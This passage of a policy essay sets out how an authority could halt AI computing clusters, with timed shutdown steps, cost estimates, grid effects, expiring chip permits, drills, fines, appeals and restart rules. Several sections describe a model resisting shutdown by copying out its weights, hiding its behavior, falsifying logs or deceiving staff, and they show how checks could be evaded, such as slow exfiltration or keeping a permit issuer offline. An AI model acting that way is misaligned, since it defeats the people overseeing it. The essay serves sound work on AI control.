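EPIC made its request because officials of San Francisco's BART transit system cut cellular service in four stations for three hours in August 2011 to disrupt a planned protest. A protocol for authenticating orders does little to restrain people who already control the switches. A cluster operator could likewise use its shutdown equipment against a tenant in a billing dispute, so the log should record every use of that equipment and who authorized it.

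### A shutdown sequence for a cluster

The following example sequence is for one 50,000-chip building that trains one model and serves another to the public. The 15-minute limit and the 24 hours for essential services come from the illustrative halt-order clause. The other times are estimates that an operator would have to test.

| Step | Fast version | Controlled version |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the order | 5 minutes | Up to 30 minutes, including a call about side effects |
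| Stop new jobs | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Deal with work in progress | Discard it, 1 minute | Save it, then stop, 5 minutes |
| Stop inference | 1 minute | 15 minutes for the public, up to 24 hours for essential services |
| Isolate the network | 1 minute, straight after verification | After the last essential service has moved |
| Preserve weights and records | 5 minutes to lock the files | 1 to 2 hours to copy and fingerprint them |
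| Power down the chips, with cooling on | 10 minutes | 1 to 2 hours |
| Confirm the result | Meter readings in 5 minutes, inspectors the same day | Inspectors watch the last steps |

The fast version is for a model that may be resisting control. The computing stops about four minutes after the operator verifies the order, and the chips lose power about 15 minutes later. The controlled version suits an order about a missing safety report or an ordinary fault in a public service.

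To verify a shutdown order, the night supervisor could check its digital signature and then call the authority on a number stored at the site. A forger would then have to both steal the signing key and intercept the call. Verification needs its own time limit, because an operator that disliked an order could otherwise delay the shutdown by prolonging the check.

The fast version isolates the network early because a model can leave the building quickly. Copying a terabyte of weights, or 8 × 10^12 bits, over a link that carries 10 gigabits per second would take:

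(8 × 10^12) ÷ 10^10 = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes

A thief or a misbehaving model could send out a full copy of the model's weights within the 15 minutes that the clause allows. Staff need a separate control network to reach the machines after cutting the main network. In a shared building, they should isolate only the machines that the order covers.

Saving a training run takes little time on fast storage. A model with a trillion weights needs about 14 bytes per weight, including the extra numbers the training software keeps, so one save is about 14 terabytes. Writing that at one terabyte per second takes 14 seconds, or perhaps a minute including the time thousands of chips need to coordinate. Stopping a suspicious job without saving keeps it from writing anything more to storage, which is worth the small cost of the lost work. If the developer saves every 30 minutes and chips rent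 for $4 an hour each, it loses at most $2 of computing per chip, or $100,000 for 50,000 chips.

Stopping inference means shutting down the model's programs and canceling its passwords and access keys, since an agent with valid credentials can keep using other companies' systems. Commercial tools for this already exist. Axios describes one from Salesforce's MuleSoft that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a customer's whole account. It can then block the agent's credentials, but not any that nobody knows the agent has.

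Powering down also destroys evidence by erasing the chips' working memory. According to Nvidia's specifications, each Blackwell chip in a standard rack has 186 gigabytes of memory, so the whole building holds about 9.3 million gigabytes. Copying all of it at one terabyte per second would take 2.6 hours, but copying one rack of 72 chips would take about 13 seconds. The operator should therefore freeze the suspicious job, copy the memory of a few racks that were running it, and then cut the power.

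The pumps and chillers should keep running throughout the shutdown, because shutting off the cooling to force a stop could damage chips that are still working, including those of other tenants.

### What a one-day stop costs

The earlier figure of $4.8 million for a day's pause at a 50,000-chip building covers only the rent on idle chips. A fuller estimate adds the cost of discarded work and an assumed four-hour restart, then subtracts the cost of unused electricity. At 103 megawatts and $50 per megawatt-hour, a day's electricity costs about $0.12 million.

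| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Idle chips: 50,000 × 24 hours × $4 | $4.8 million |
| Discarded work: 50,000 × 0.5 hours × $4 | $0.1 million |
| Restart: 50,000 × 4 hours × $4 | $0.8 million |
| Electricity saved | −$0.12 million |
| Total | about $5.6 million |

The total depends most on the rental price, which large customers negotiate privately. At $3 an hour the total is about $4.2 million, and at $6 it is about $8.4 million. These figures exclude the business a developer loses when its model comes out late or its customers leave.

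### Cutting the power from outside

People often ask why a government couldn't simply have the utility disconnect a dangerous data center. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, examined that question for the United States and concluded that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power fast enough. They place disconnection last on a ladder of six responses, because it is the least precise and the most expensive:

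1. The developer or the company using the model detects the problem. This fails if the model hides what it is doing or nobody is watching closely.
2. The developer or cloud provider disconnects the model from the network and cancels its credentials. The model may have others that no human knows about.
3. The developer shuts down the model, but copies may be running on machines it doesn't control.
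4. The data center operator shuts down the building. The operator may be unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time.
5. Network companies cut every connection under a government order. Many private companies would have to act, and one missed connection could be enough to defeat the effort.
6. The utility cuts the power. Backup generators may keep the building running, or the model may use computers abroad.

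The ladder's steps can fail together. Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable system could deceive or coerce the people who would order a shutdown, or feed them false readings so that they see no reason to act. Such a system would try to cause a series of failures that looks like very bad luck.

Electricity law deals with matters such as unpaid bills and overloaded lines. It has no provision for urgently disconnecting a customer because its computers threaten people thousands of miles away, as Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains. Officials could go to court, but the model might copy itself elsewhere before a judge ruled. Officials might disregard the legal obstacles in a disaster that threatened the whole country, but Colgan and colleagues are concerned with a less extreme emergency, in which people would still expect the government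 to follow the law.

A halt-order clause would strengthen the fourth step. The operator would already have agreed to obey, so the authority could penalize a refusal without first winning a court case, and an emergency contact would make the operator easier to reach. But the clause would not help with the main example used by Colgan and colleagues, in which a medium-sized firm adapts a licensed model for hacking and runs it on rented machines, and the model breaks into several hundred organizations. Such a site could be well below the licensing threshold, in which case the government would need some other power to stop it.

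### What a sudden stop does to the grid

Disconnection can also harm other grid users, because generation has to match demand from moment to moment. If a large customer suddenly stops drawing power, the frequency and voltage rise, and a big enough rise can damage equipment.

At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a protective device failed on a high-voltage line in Northern Virginia, causing six brief faults in 82 seconds. About 1,500 megawatts of data center load disconnected from the grid, according to the *Incident Review* from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes grid reliability standards. This happened without any disconnection by the utility, because many data centers had equipment that counted voltage disturbances and switched to backup power after three within a minute. Most of that load stayed off the grid for hours. Grid frequency rose only from 60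 to 60.047 hertz, but operators had to act to bring the voltage down.

A larger event followed on July 22, 2026, when about 3,800 megawatts of data center load disconnected from the grid in Virginia. PJM, which runs the grid there and in much of the eastern United States, brought supply and demand back within the required range in nine minutes. Six days earlier, federal regulators had ordered NERC to submit a first set of enforceable standards for large computing customers by December 31, 2026. PJM expects that requirements for staying connected during brief faults will follow in 2027.

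Halting one 103-megawatt building would be a small disturbance by comparison. Stopping all the computing at Abilene would remove up to 824 megawatts, a little more than half of the 2024 loss. A general halt would be more serious, because five sites of that size would remove more than 4,000 megawatts. The authority would need to stagger the stops and warn grid operators. Judging by PJM's recovery time, gaps of about ten minutes might be enough, so the five stops would be spread over about 40 minutes. A grid smaller than PJM's might need longer gaps.

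The operator has to stagger the shutdown of the jobs, not just the power switches, because idle chips draw much less power than busy ones and most of the load disappears within seconds of the jobs stopping. This conflicts with stopping a dangerous model quickly, but the operator could stop that model at once and wind down the rest of the building's work in stages.

### The Texas curtailment law

Texas already requires utilities to prepare to reduce the power that large sites draw. Senate Bill 6, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025, requires a protocol for cutting the load of customers connected directly to the high-voltage network during shortages so severe that some customers must lose power. Utilities must install any necessary equipment before connecting the customer. The requirement applies to sites connected after December 31, 2025, except certain critical industrial and natural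 gas facilities.

The law also covers backup generators at new or expanded sites that draw more than 75 megawatts, a threshold the state's utility commission can lower. A site whose generators can supply at least half of its demand must tell the utility about them. In an emergency, the grid operator can have the utility require the site to reduce its load or switch to those generators, but only after the operator has used its other options.

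The law does not create a way to halt AI computing, because a site that switches to its generators can keep every chip running. The grid operator can use the law only to deal with a power shortage, and the main duty falls on the utility. Still, a state with a strong interest in attracting data centers was willing to require that cutoff equipment be installed before they connect. An AI license could also require switches between the generators and the chips before a site connects.

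### Chips that stop unless someone renews them

All these methods require somebody to act. An expiring chip license reverses this, because the chip stops unless the issuer keeps renewing its permission to run. A typical design would work as follows:

1. The manufacturer builds into the chip a public key that can recognize the issuer's signature.
2. The chip generates a random number, and the owner sends it to the issuer.
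3. The issuer signs a permit containing that number and an expiry point. The number prevents the owner from reusing an old permit.
4. The chip checks the signature and runs until the permit expires. It then stops, or slows to a crawl, until it gets a new one.

The authority would not need the operator's cooperation to stop the chips, but it might have to wait for their permits to expire. If permits last 30 days, a training run of one to three weeks could finish on a single permit. If they last an hour, a short outage at the issuer would stop every chip that depends on it. If the issuer sends a new three-day permit every day, it could be offline for two days without stopping any chips, but a refusal to renew would take two to three days to work. Expiring permits are therefore better suited to an operator that defies an order than to an emergency that requires a shutdown within minutes.

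The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed chips of this kind in 2024. Two designs from 2025 differ mainly in how much they control. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes a separate processor beside the AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. This processor can monitor what the chip is doing, so it could block training runs above a set size and allow other work. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes thousands of independent security blocks spread across the chip, each of which checks the permit. An attacker could not bypass the permit check by disabling a few blocks, but the design is essentially an on-off switch. The first design would be more useful to a regulator that wanted to let harmless work continue, while the second seems easier to build because it doesn't have to distinguish between kinds of work.

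Neither design is in commercial use. Some of the components exist, since Nvidia's recent data center chips already contain secret keys and load control software only if it has a valid signature. These components would need much better protection against an owner who can take the chip apart. Barnett and colleagues gave hardware-enabled mechanisms their lowest grade for technical readiness and gave their highest to data center controls, including kill switches for chips. An authority that wants shutdown to be the default could today require a timer on each row's power supply that cuts the power unless the authority renews it. Inspectors would have to check the timer because an operator could bypass it with new wiring.

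Nvidia opposes building off switches into chips. In a company blog post on August 5, 2025, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that Nvidia's chips do not have kill switches and should not. He argued that a permanent control in the hardware gives hackers and hostile governments a single point to attack and would damage trust in American technology. He cited the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption device with built-in government access, in which researchers found security flaws. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to object, since Chinese regulators had summoned it days earlier over suspected backdoors in a chip it sold in China. A year later, the Washington Examiner made a stronger claim about the AI Kill Switch Act in the title of *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026).

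Proponents can reply that an expiring permit gives hackers no remote "stop" command to send. The *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* design would also be open source, so outsiders could look for flaws, whereas Reber's post was largely about secret backdoors. These replies are persuasive up to a point, but expiring permits shift the danger to the issuer. A thief who stole the signing key could issue permits to anyone, and an attacker who kept the issuer offline for long enough could stop every licensed cluster. Splitting the key among five offices, any three of which could sign together, would reduce both risks. Limiting the mechanism to chips for frontier-scale clusters would keep a failure from stopping smaller customers' machines.

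### Drills, channels and backup staff

Of the measures discussed here, NC12, the British amendment that never reached a vote, contained the most detailed duties to prepare for a halt. Any regulations made under UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* would have had to require data center operators to install the necessary equipment, provide secure channels for the minister's use, and hold regular emergency exercises to show that they could receive a direction safely and carry it out. Breaking the rules would have been a crime. The regulations could also have let officials close the premises or turn off the systems themselves, but this would work only if the officials knew the building.

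NC12 did not require backup staff, but a secure channel is useless if nobody answers. Filling one position around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, so an operator needs about five people to cover vacations and illness. Two positions take about ten. Any one employee should be able to stop the cluster, but restarting it should take two. A model or a criminal that deceived or threatened one employee then could not keep the chips running if the other employee on duty noticed.

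The authority should also have several people to call. If each of three contacts answers within five minutes 90% of the time, the chance that none of them does is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%

This is true only if their failures are unrelated. A single phone outage could make all three unreachable, so the license should require at least two channels that don't share equipment, such as a landline and a satellite phone. Neither should depend on the cluster's own network, because the staff may have just cut it.

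Drills can range from a phone call to a real shutdown. Calling the night staff costs almost nothing and could happen every month. Stopping ten racks for an hour costs about $2,900 at $4 per chip-hour, which is affordable every quarter. Stopping the whole building for an hour, with four more to restart, costs about $1 million, but an operator could do it once a year during planned maintenance. Some drills should be unannounced, and at least one should give the staff false readings that show a model behaving normally, to test whether they still obey the shutdown order.

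Passing many drills is only limited evidence that an operator's shutdown procedure is reliable. An operator that passes 20 drills in a row could still have a true failure rate as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. After 60 passes in a row, which would take five years of monthly drills, the upper limit is about 5%. These figures assume that a real emergency would resemble the drills, but a hostile model would try to make it different.

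The license also has to specify what happens when a drill fails or doesn't take place. The NRC's template generally lets a plant extend the interval between routine tests by up to 25%, which would give a 90-day drill about three weeks of leeway. If the operator missed the extended date or failed the drill, it could have seven days to fix the problem and pass. If it didn't, it would have to pause training.

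### Confirming that the chips stopped

A meter at the grid connection cannot confirm that a data center has shut down, because the center may have switched to backup power. In July 2024, such meters would have shown demand fall by 1,500 megawatts while the data centers involved were still running. The authority needs to receive readings directly from meters between the backup supplies and the chips.

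After the chips lose power, these meters would detect even the 500 hidden chips that a building's meter could miss when the building is busy. Coolant readings provide a separate check, since running chips keep warming the water. If the order stops only one tenant's jobs, the building stays busy, so the authority has to rely on readings from that tenant's racks.

Network equipment can show that traffic has stopped on every listed cable, but not on unlisted ones. Inspectors can look for unlisted cables, open a random sample of racks, check that the switches are physically off, and compare the log's latest fingerprint with the authority's copy. The meter and network readings arrive within minutes, but the physical checks take most of a day, so the authority might treat the stop as provisional until the inspectors finish.

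None of these checks can show whether somebody had already copied the weights. A rushed transfer might appear in the traffic records, but a patient thief could spread a terabyte over 30 days:

(8 × 10^12 bits) ÷ (2,592,000 seconds) ≈ 3 million bits per second

A single high-definition video stream uses about that much, so the transfer would be very hard to notice in a large data center's ordinary traffic. An employee could also carry the file out on a few portable drives.

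After a confirmed stop, the authority would still have to look for copies of the model elsewhere. Barnett and colleagues suggest tracing internet addresses and having cloud companies, payment services and online job platforms check who their customers are, so that a model acting alone would struggle to rent machines. They think a model confined to data centers would be relatively straightforward to shut down, but they doubt that anyone could stop one that had spread to large numbers of personal computers. The last resorts they list for further research include shutting down parts of the electrical grid and using electromagnetic weapons to disable electronics across a wide area.

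## Penalties, appeals and permission to restart

A shutdown procedure works only if the people in charge of the cluster carry it out, and some will have reasons not to. A developer two days from the end of a training run may decide to finish it before disputing the order. An operator that rents out its machines may fear lawsuits from tenants. Executives may sincerely believe the authority is mistaken, and they would usually be right under the invented figures used earlier, in which only 8% of alarms were real.

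Penalties can persuade an unwilling company to comply, but they do little in two other cases that Colgan and colleagues describe: when people can't agree quickly enough that a system is out of control, and when the model falsifies its logs so that the company's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

### Fines of $20 million a day

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security fine a company up to $2 million a day for breaching the Act's ordinary duties. The maximum fine for defying an emergency order would be $20 million a day.

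The largest developers could easily afford that. Anthropic reported about $81 billion in annualized revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) as of October 31, 2026, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026).

$81 billion ÷ 365 ≈ $222 million a day

$20 million ÷ $222 million ≈ 9%

The maximum fine for each day a company disobeyed would thus equal a little over two hours of Anthropic's revenue. For a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion, or $137 million a day, it would equal three and a half hours of revenue. But the smallest company the bill covers, with annual revenue of $500 million, or $1.4 million a day, could owe almost 15 days' revenue for each day it disobeyed.

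A company that disobeys an order against one model gains less than its full revenue, because obeying would leave its other models on sale, and some customers would switch to those or wait. But a halt saves the company very little money. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments at $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030, an average of about $297 million a day. It would presumably owe most of that money whether or not a particular model was running.

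A model in training has no sales yet, so a company that disobeys a suspension order gains by releasing the model sooner. Suppose a new model will earn $50 million a day more than the one it replaces, and obeying the order would delay it by a week. Disobeying is then worth $350 million, while the maximum fine for seven days is $140 million. If the executives think they have only an even chance of having to pay, they may count the fine as $70 million.

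The Secretary can impose a fine only after giving notice and an opportunity for a hearing. A company could therefore finish a three-week training run before paying anything. At $20 million a day for 21 days, it would owe at most $420 million, which is less than two days of Anthropic's revenue.

The bill also excuses a violation that results from a "technical defect" if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering the defect. This exception is reasonable when a reporting system sends a form late, but a company whose off switch failed in an emergency could take four weeks to repair it and perhaps owe no penalty. Congress should exclude violations of emergency orders from the exception.

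Fines tied to turnover, a company's total sales, rise with its size. The European Union's AI Act allows fines on developers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. On turnover of $81 billion, 3% is $2.4 billion, or about 120 days of fines at the American bill's maximum rate. Singapore's maximum is 10%, but only of local turnover.

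A percentage-based fine can still be too low for an ongoing violation. Under another EU law, the Digital Markets Act, regulators can charge a large platform up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it fails to comply. For Anthropic, that would be about $11 million a day, roughly half the American bill's maximum. These laws also base fines on the previous financial year's turnover, so a company whose sales have since tripled pays a third of what it would on current sales. A license could instead set the daily maximum at $20 million or twice the company's average daily revenue in the latest quarter, whichever is higher.

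### Prosecution, closure and loss of the license

Fines did little to improve the Peach Bottom nuclear plant. Its owner paid $485,000 in civil penalties between 1970 and 1987, according to GAO, but operators were still sleeping on duty. After the plant was shut down, the NRC proposed a record fine of $1.25 million. It also fined 33 present or former operators $500 to $1,000 each, its first penalties against individual operators (Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed*). The shutdown cost the company far more, about $250 million including its share of the fine (Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*).

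Shareholders pay a company's fine, whereas a criminal charge could apply personally to an executive who orders staff to keep the chips running. The American bill contains no criminal penalties. NC12, the kill switch amendment in the UK Parliament that MPs never voted on, would have made it an offense to breach the duties that regulations would place on operators, such as installing equipment and holding exercises. The offense did not expressly cover disobeying the minister's direction, but ministers could probably have closed that gap in the regulations, because the list of duties was open-ended.

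The threat of prosecution can deter operators from defying a suspension order, but a criminal case takes too long to stop defiance already under way. A license should apply the offense to the people who decide to disobey, and protect a night supervisor who stops the chips against a manager's instructions. It should also state that an operator that obeys a genuine order owes its tenants nothing for the interruption.

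If an operator refuses to stop, someone else has to shut the site down. Regulations under NC12 could have let officials do this if they reasonably believed that someone was committing the offense, had committed it or might be about to. The American bill gives officials no such power, but the Secretary can refer the case to the Attorney General, who can ask a federal district court for an order. If the company defied the order as well, a judge could hold it in contempt. This process might take days, even with a cooperative judge.

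The threat of losing the license matters most to an operator that wants to stay in business. At $4 per chip-hour, a 50,000-chip building earns about $1.75 billion a year before costs, so losing the license for a year would cost as much as 88 days of the maximum fine. But an authority might hesitate to revoke a license because doing so also evicts tenants who did nothing wrong. Revocation may not hurt the developer at all if another operator has room. To prevent this, the authority could forbid other license holders to rent to a developer that has defied an order.

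### Three ways to challenge an order

A company that receives a mistaken order needs a quick way to get it corrected. The two AI proposals and the NRC's rule in the Code of Federal Regulations handle this differently:

| | AI Kill Switch Act | NC12 | NRC immediately effective order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Bill | Amendment that MPs never voted on | In force |
| First step | Petition the Secretary within 48 hours | Apply to the High Court | Ask the presiding officer to set aside the urgency, normally within 20 days |
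| Order during the challenge | Remains in force | Not stated | Remains in force |
| Time to decide | Five days; silence means refusal | Not stated | "Expeditiously" |
| Test | Not stated | Any order the court thinks fit | Adequate evidence for the order and its urgency |
| Further review | D.C. Circuit, on a petition within 60 days | Ordinary appeals | Full hearing, then the courts |
| Compensation | None provided | Court may order it | None provided |

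On paper, the American bill gives companies the quickest answer. Even a company that petitions at the last moment would have one within seven days of the order, with silence counting as a refusal. But the Secretary who issued the order also decides the petition and doesn't have to give reasons for rejecting it. The first independent review would come from the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. The bill doesn't stop that court from pausing the order, which courts can normally do if the challenger is likely to win and would otherwise suffer irreparable harm.

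The NRC's procedure is fairer but slower. The presiding officer can hear live witnesses, though neither side can issue subpoenas or demand the other's documents for this purpose. NRC staff bear the final burden of showing that the urgency is justified, as the NRC confirmed in the Federal Register (2015). An AI authority could accept the same burden only if it had the logs, since the developer would hold most of the other evidence. It would also need to shorten the 20-day period, because a cluster the size of Abilene might finish a training run like Grok 4's in that time.

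Under NC12, the High Court could have confirmed, changed or canceled the requirements, added new ones or ordered compensation. But operators could have used this procedure only when officials had closed the premises or turned off the systems themselves. An operator that obeyed the minister's direction would have had to use ordinary judicial review, in which English courts rarely award damages. An operator that refused until officials arrived would therefore have had a better chance of compensation than one that obeyed. A license should reserve compensation for operators that stop promptly.

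### Notice before suspending a license

A general rule in 5 U.S.C. 558(c) covers all federal licenses. Before an agency starts proceedings to suspend or revoke a license, it must give the holder written notice of the facts that may justify the step and a chance to show that it complies with the law or to start complying.

The agency can skip the notice if the holder acted willfully or if "public health, interest, or safety requires otherwise." If a cluster's logging system broke down, the authority would normally have to let the operator repair it before moving to suspend the license. It would not have to offer that chance if the operator had deleted the logs on purpose, or if a model was breaking into hospital networks. "Public interest" could be stretched to cover almost anything, so the authority should have to state in each order which exception it is using and why.

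Section 558(c) also makes it harder to stop a cluster by letting its permission expire. If the holder of a license for a continuing activity applies for renewal on time, the old license remains valid until the agency makes a final decision, so a one-year license would not end automatically after a year. Federal law defines "license" broadly enough to include most forms of agency permission, so an operator might argue that the same rule covers the expiring chip permits described earlier, if the government issued them. The chips would stop anyway, but the operator could sue. To prevent such suits, Congress would have to exempt the permits expressly, because under the U.S. Code a later law cannot override section 558 by implication.

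### Due process and compensation

An operator could also bring constitutional claims. The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from depriving anyone of property without due process of law, which usually means notice and a hearing beforehand. The Supreme Court allows exceptions in emergencies. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), it upheld a law that let the government immediately stop surface mining that endangered the public. The law set out specific grounds for a stop, and a mine operator could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days.

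The review after a suspension has to be prompt. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a harness racing trainer for 15 days after a drug test on a horse. The Supreme Court accepted that the state could suspend him before a hearing, but ruled against the state because the law did not guarantee a quick hearing afterward. The suspension could have ended before the state decided whether it was justified, and the same could happen with a 72-hour halt. The NRC used similar reasoning about fairness when it drafted its procedure, concluding that an accelerated hearing properly balances private and government interests.

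The American bill's five-day deadline resembles the one in *Hodel*, but it doesn't provide much of a hearing, because officials can let the five days pass without responding. A judge could reasonably ask for a short written answer from an official who had not signed the order.

An operator's other constitutional claim would be that the halt took its property without compensation. Winning would bring the operator money but not permission to restart. Having agreed to a suspension clause before construction would weaken the operator's claim, as explained earlier. Two Supreme Court cases also suggest that a short halt would rarely count as a taking. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958), the Court denied compensation to gold mine owners whom the government had ordered to stop mining for more than two years during the Second World War. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), it held that a 32-month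 ban on building near Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, but suggested that bans of more than a year might deserve special skepticism.

AI chips lose value much faster than land or gold. A one-year halt could use up a large part of a cluster's useful life, so the cases on mines and building plots may not reassure a government that wants a long halt.

Congress could choose to compensate license holders for mistaken halts even if the Constitution does not require it. The earlier example had about ten false alarms a year among 20 clusters. If each one stopped a 50,000-chip building for a day at a cost of $5.6 million, compensation would total $56 million a year, or $2.8 million per cluster. A levy of that size on license holders would be tiny compared with $1.75 billion in annual rent. Compensation should come from a fund built from this levy rather than from the authority's budget,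 because officials worried about their own budget might hesitate to order a halt, as the NRC did over Davis-Besse. Covering lost profits as well would make the fund far more expensive.

### Guarding against political misuse

The June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models show why people might distrust a halt power. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 and gave no specific details of the security concern. The company said it had seen a demonstration of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, but that this revealed only minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could find without a bypass.

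Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger. But Zafar (2026) notes in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that the government never explained the controls, which came after the Pentagon had flagged the company as a supply-chain risk. The timing does not establish a motive, but without published findings, outsiders could not tell whether officials were responding to a danger or punishing a company they were already in dispute with. Anthropic did not object to the power itself. In a statement published in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), it supported a statutory process for blocking unsafe models that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts."

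Requiring written findings would prevent an official from ordering a halt first and looking for a reason later. This might delay the order by 20 or 30 minutes if a one-page form is enough at the start, and the authority could supply the full reasons the next day. A time limit on the halt adds no delay, but Indian officials' repeated internet shutdowns show that it needs another rule with it, such as requiring new evidence for each extension.

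Reports to the legislature also don't delay enforcement, because they come after the order. Under the American bill, the report must name the company and describe the finding and each action ordered. Legislators could then notice if most orders targeted companies that had criticized the president. But a report doesn't allow a company to restart its cluster, and the president's allies may control the committee that receives it.

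Independent review offers the strongest protection but can cause the longest delay. A model that takes 20,000 actions over a 48-hour weekend, roughly the scale of the Hugging Face intrusion, would take more than 800 while the authority waited two hours for a judge. In an emergency, it is better to let the order take effect immediately and have a judge with technical advisers review it within 72 hours. For less urgent matters, such as a missing safety report, the review can come first.

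An official could evade these safeguards by threatening a halt in private and never signing one, and a company might give in quietly to keep its models running. The license could require the authority and the company to record any conversation about a possible halt and give the records to the reviewing judge. The authority should also record decisions not to act, since a politician can misuse the power to protect a friendly company as well as to attack a hostile one.

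### How Peach Bottom reopened

Philadelphia Electric needed more than two years to persuade the NRC to let Peach Bottom run again after the March 1987 order. It submitted its first plan that August, blaming poor plant managers, delays in training new operators, an outdated station culture and slow corporate managers. The NRC's staff put the plan aside in October. According to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988), the company had not dealt with its inability to find and fix problems, or shown how its proposed actions would address the causes it had listed.

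The company reorganized its management and wrote a new plan. In January 1988 the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's safety body, criticized an interim version as insufficient. A revision in April linked nine issues from the shutdown order to four root causes, and each cause to specific remedies. NRC staff accepted it in October 1988, 19 months after the order.

That May, the NRC had told the Senate that carrying out the approved plan would become the essential test for restarting. The company had to show both that it had made its changes and that they worked. Inspectors therefore examined the managers' qualifications and met with operators to judge whether the new training was likely to improve their work. They also looked at the plant itself, which had about 11,200 open maintenance items in April 1988, including 3,200 on safety-related equipment. The NRC and the company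 held nine public meetings, and the governments of Pennsylvania and Maryland commented on the plan.

In April 1989 the commissioners voted 3 to 0 to lift the order. The company still had to complete a technical checklist before running at full power. The first reactor stayed shut until May 22 and the second until December 11, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*.

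Throughout this period, the NRC had no written criteria for what it or the company should do after a shutdown. GAO thought the agency had acted reasonably but recommended that it write criteria that included an approved repair plan, inspections to check the repairs, independent review of the NRC's own actions and public participation. The NRC adopted guidelines with all four in March 1990.

The first reactor at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant was shut for 783 days. Leaving a 50,000-chip building idle for that long would cost about $3.8 billion, at $4.8 million a day, and its chips would be badly out of date by the end. An AI authority would need to write its restart criteria before it first orders a halt.

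### Deciding when a cluster may restart

The NRC's procedure for troubled plants that are shut down is *Oversight of Reactor Facilities in a Shutdown Condition* (2023), which the agency's manual index still listed as current in August 2026. An oversight panel, which typically includes the plant's senior resident inspector, draws up a restart checklist and records why each item is on it. The panel can add serious problems found during the shutdown, even if they are unrelated to the original one.

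Once the company finishes the work needed for restart, the panel recommends in writing whether the plant is safe to run. A regional administrator normally decides whether to allow the restart, with the agreement of two senior officials, but a plant under a shutdown order may need the commissioners' approval to restart. The panel then usually monitors the plant for another three to six months.

Neither AI proposal is as complete. Under NC12, regulations would have required an operator to report the incident and take steps to prevent another before reopening. The amendment did not specify who would judge those steps or how quickly. It also placed the duty on the data center operator, which usually cannot repair a tenant's model.

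The American bill sets no test for restarting. A company has 48 hours to petition the Secretary, and it has no stated right to petition again if it repairs its model in the second week. The D.C. Circuit could decide whether the order was lawful, but that would not settle whether the repair works.

The June controls ended in stages. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers but kept the restrictions on Fable 5 (Fortune, 2026). Four days later the government lifted the controls on both models, after the company added safeguards (Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). Restoring access in stages was sensible, but other developers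 could not learn from Lutnick's explanation what they would have to do to restart.

To restart a halted cluster, the developer could submit an explanation of what happened, test results for the repair and the fingerprint of the version it wants to run. The operator would have to produce complete logs and pass a shutdown drill. The model could then run for a day on 5% of the cluster's chips, without internet access, before the authority allowed a full restart.

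Unlike a reactor owner, an AI developer can return to a model version saved before the problem began. This is safer than correcting a model that has hidden its behavior, because training it to pass a test may teach it to hide that behavior better. The earlier version may still have the same flaw, so it would need closer monitoring for several months. An official who did not order the halt should decide whether to allow the restart, so that nobody has to admit a mistake to approve it.

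The clause must also specify what happens if the authority makes no decision. The Peach Bottom reactors stayed shut until the NRC acted. Under the surface mining law upheld in *Hodel*, an order to stop mining expires after 30 days unless the government holds a public hearing at or near the mine. A halt that lasts until the authority lifts it protects the public if officials are slow, but a two-week delay would cost the owner of a 50,000-chip building about $67 million. A halt that expires automatically puts pressure on the authority instead, but it also gives an attacker a reason to knock the authority's computers offline until the time runs out.

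A license can provide for suspension in two stages. The first order would lapse after 72 hours unless the authority renewed it, not counting any time when the authority had an outage. If the reviewing judge then confirmed the danger, the halt would last until someone lifted it. The authority would then have ten days to answer each application to restart, and any application it didn't answer in time would go to the judge.

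### When there is no single fault to repair

A general halt is harder to end, because no company can submit a repair plan for a problem that affects the whole industry. In the earlier example of a common training method that teaches models to hide what they are doing, a developer could follow every rule and still have no way to earn permission to restart. The NRC's *Implementation of the Reactor Oversight Process at Reactor Facilities* (2025) is a separate procedure for plants in long shutdowns for reasons unrelated to their performance. An AI authority would need to make the same distinction.

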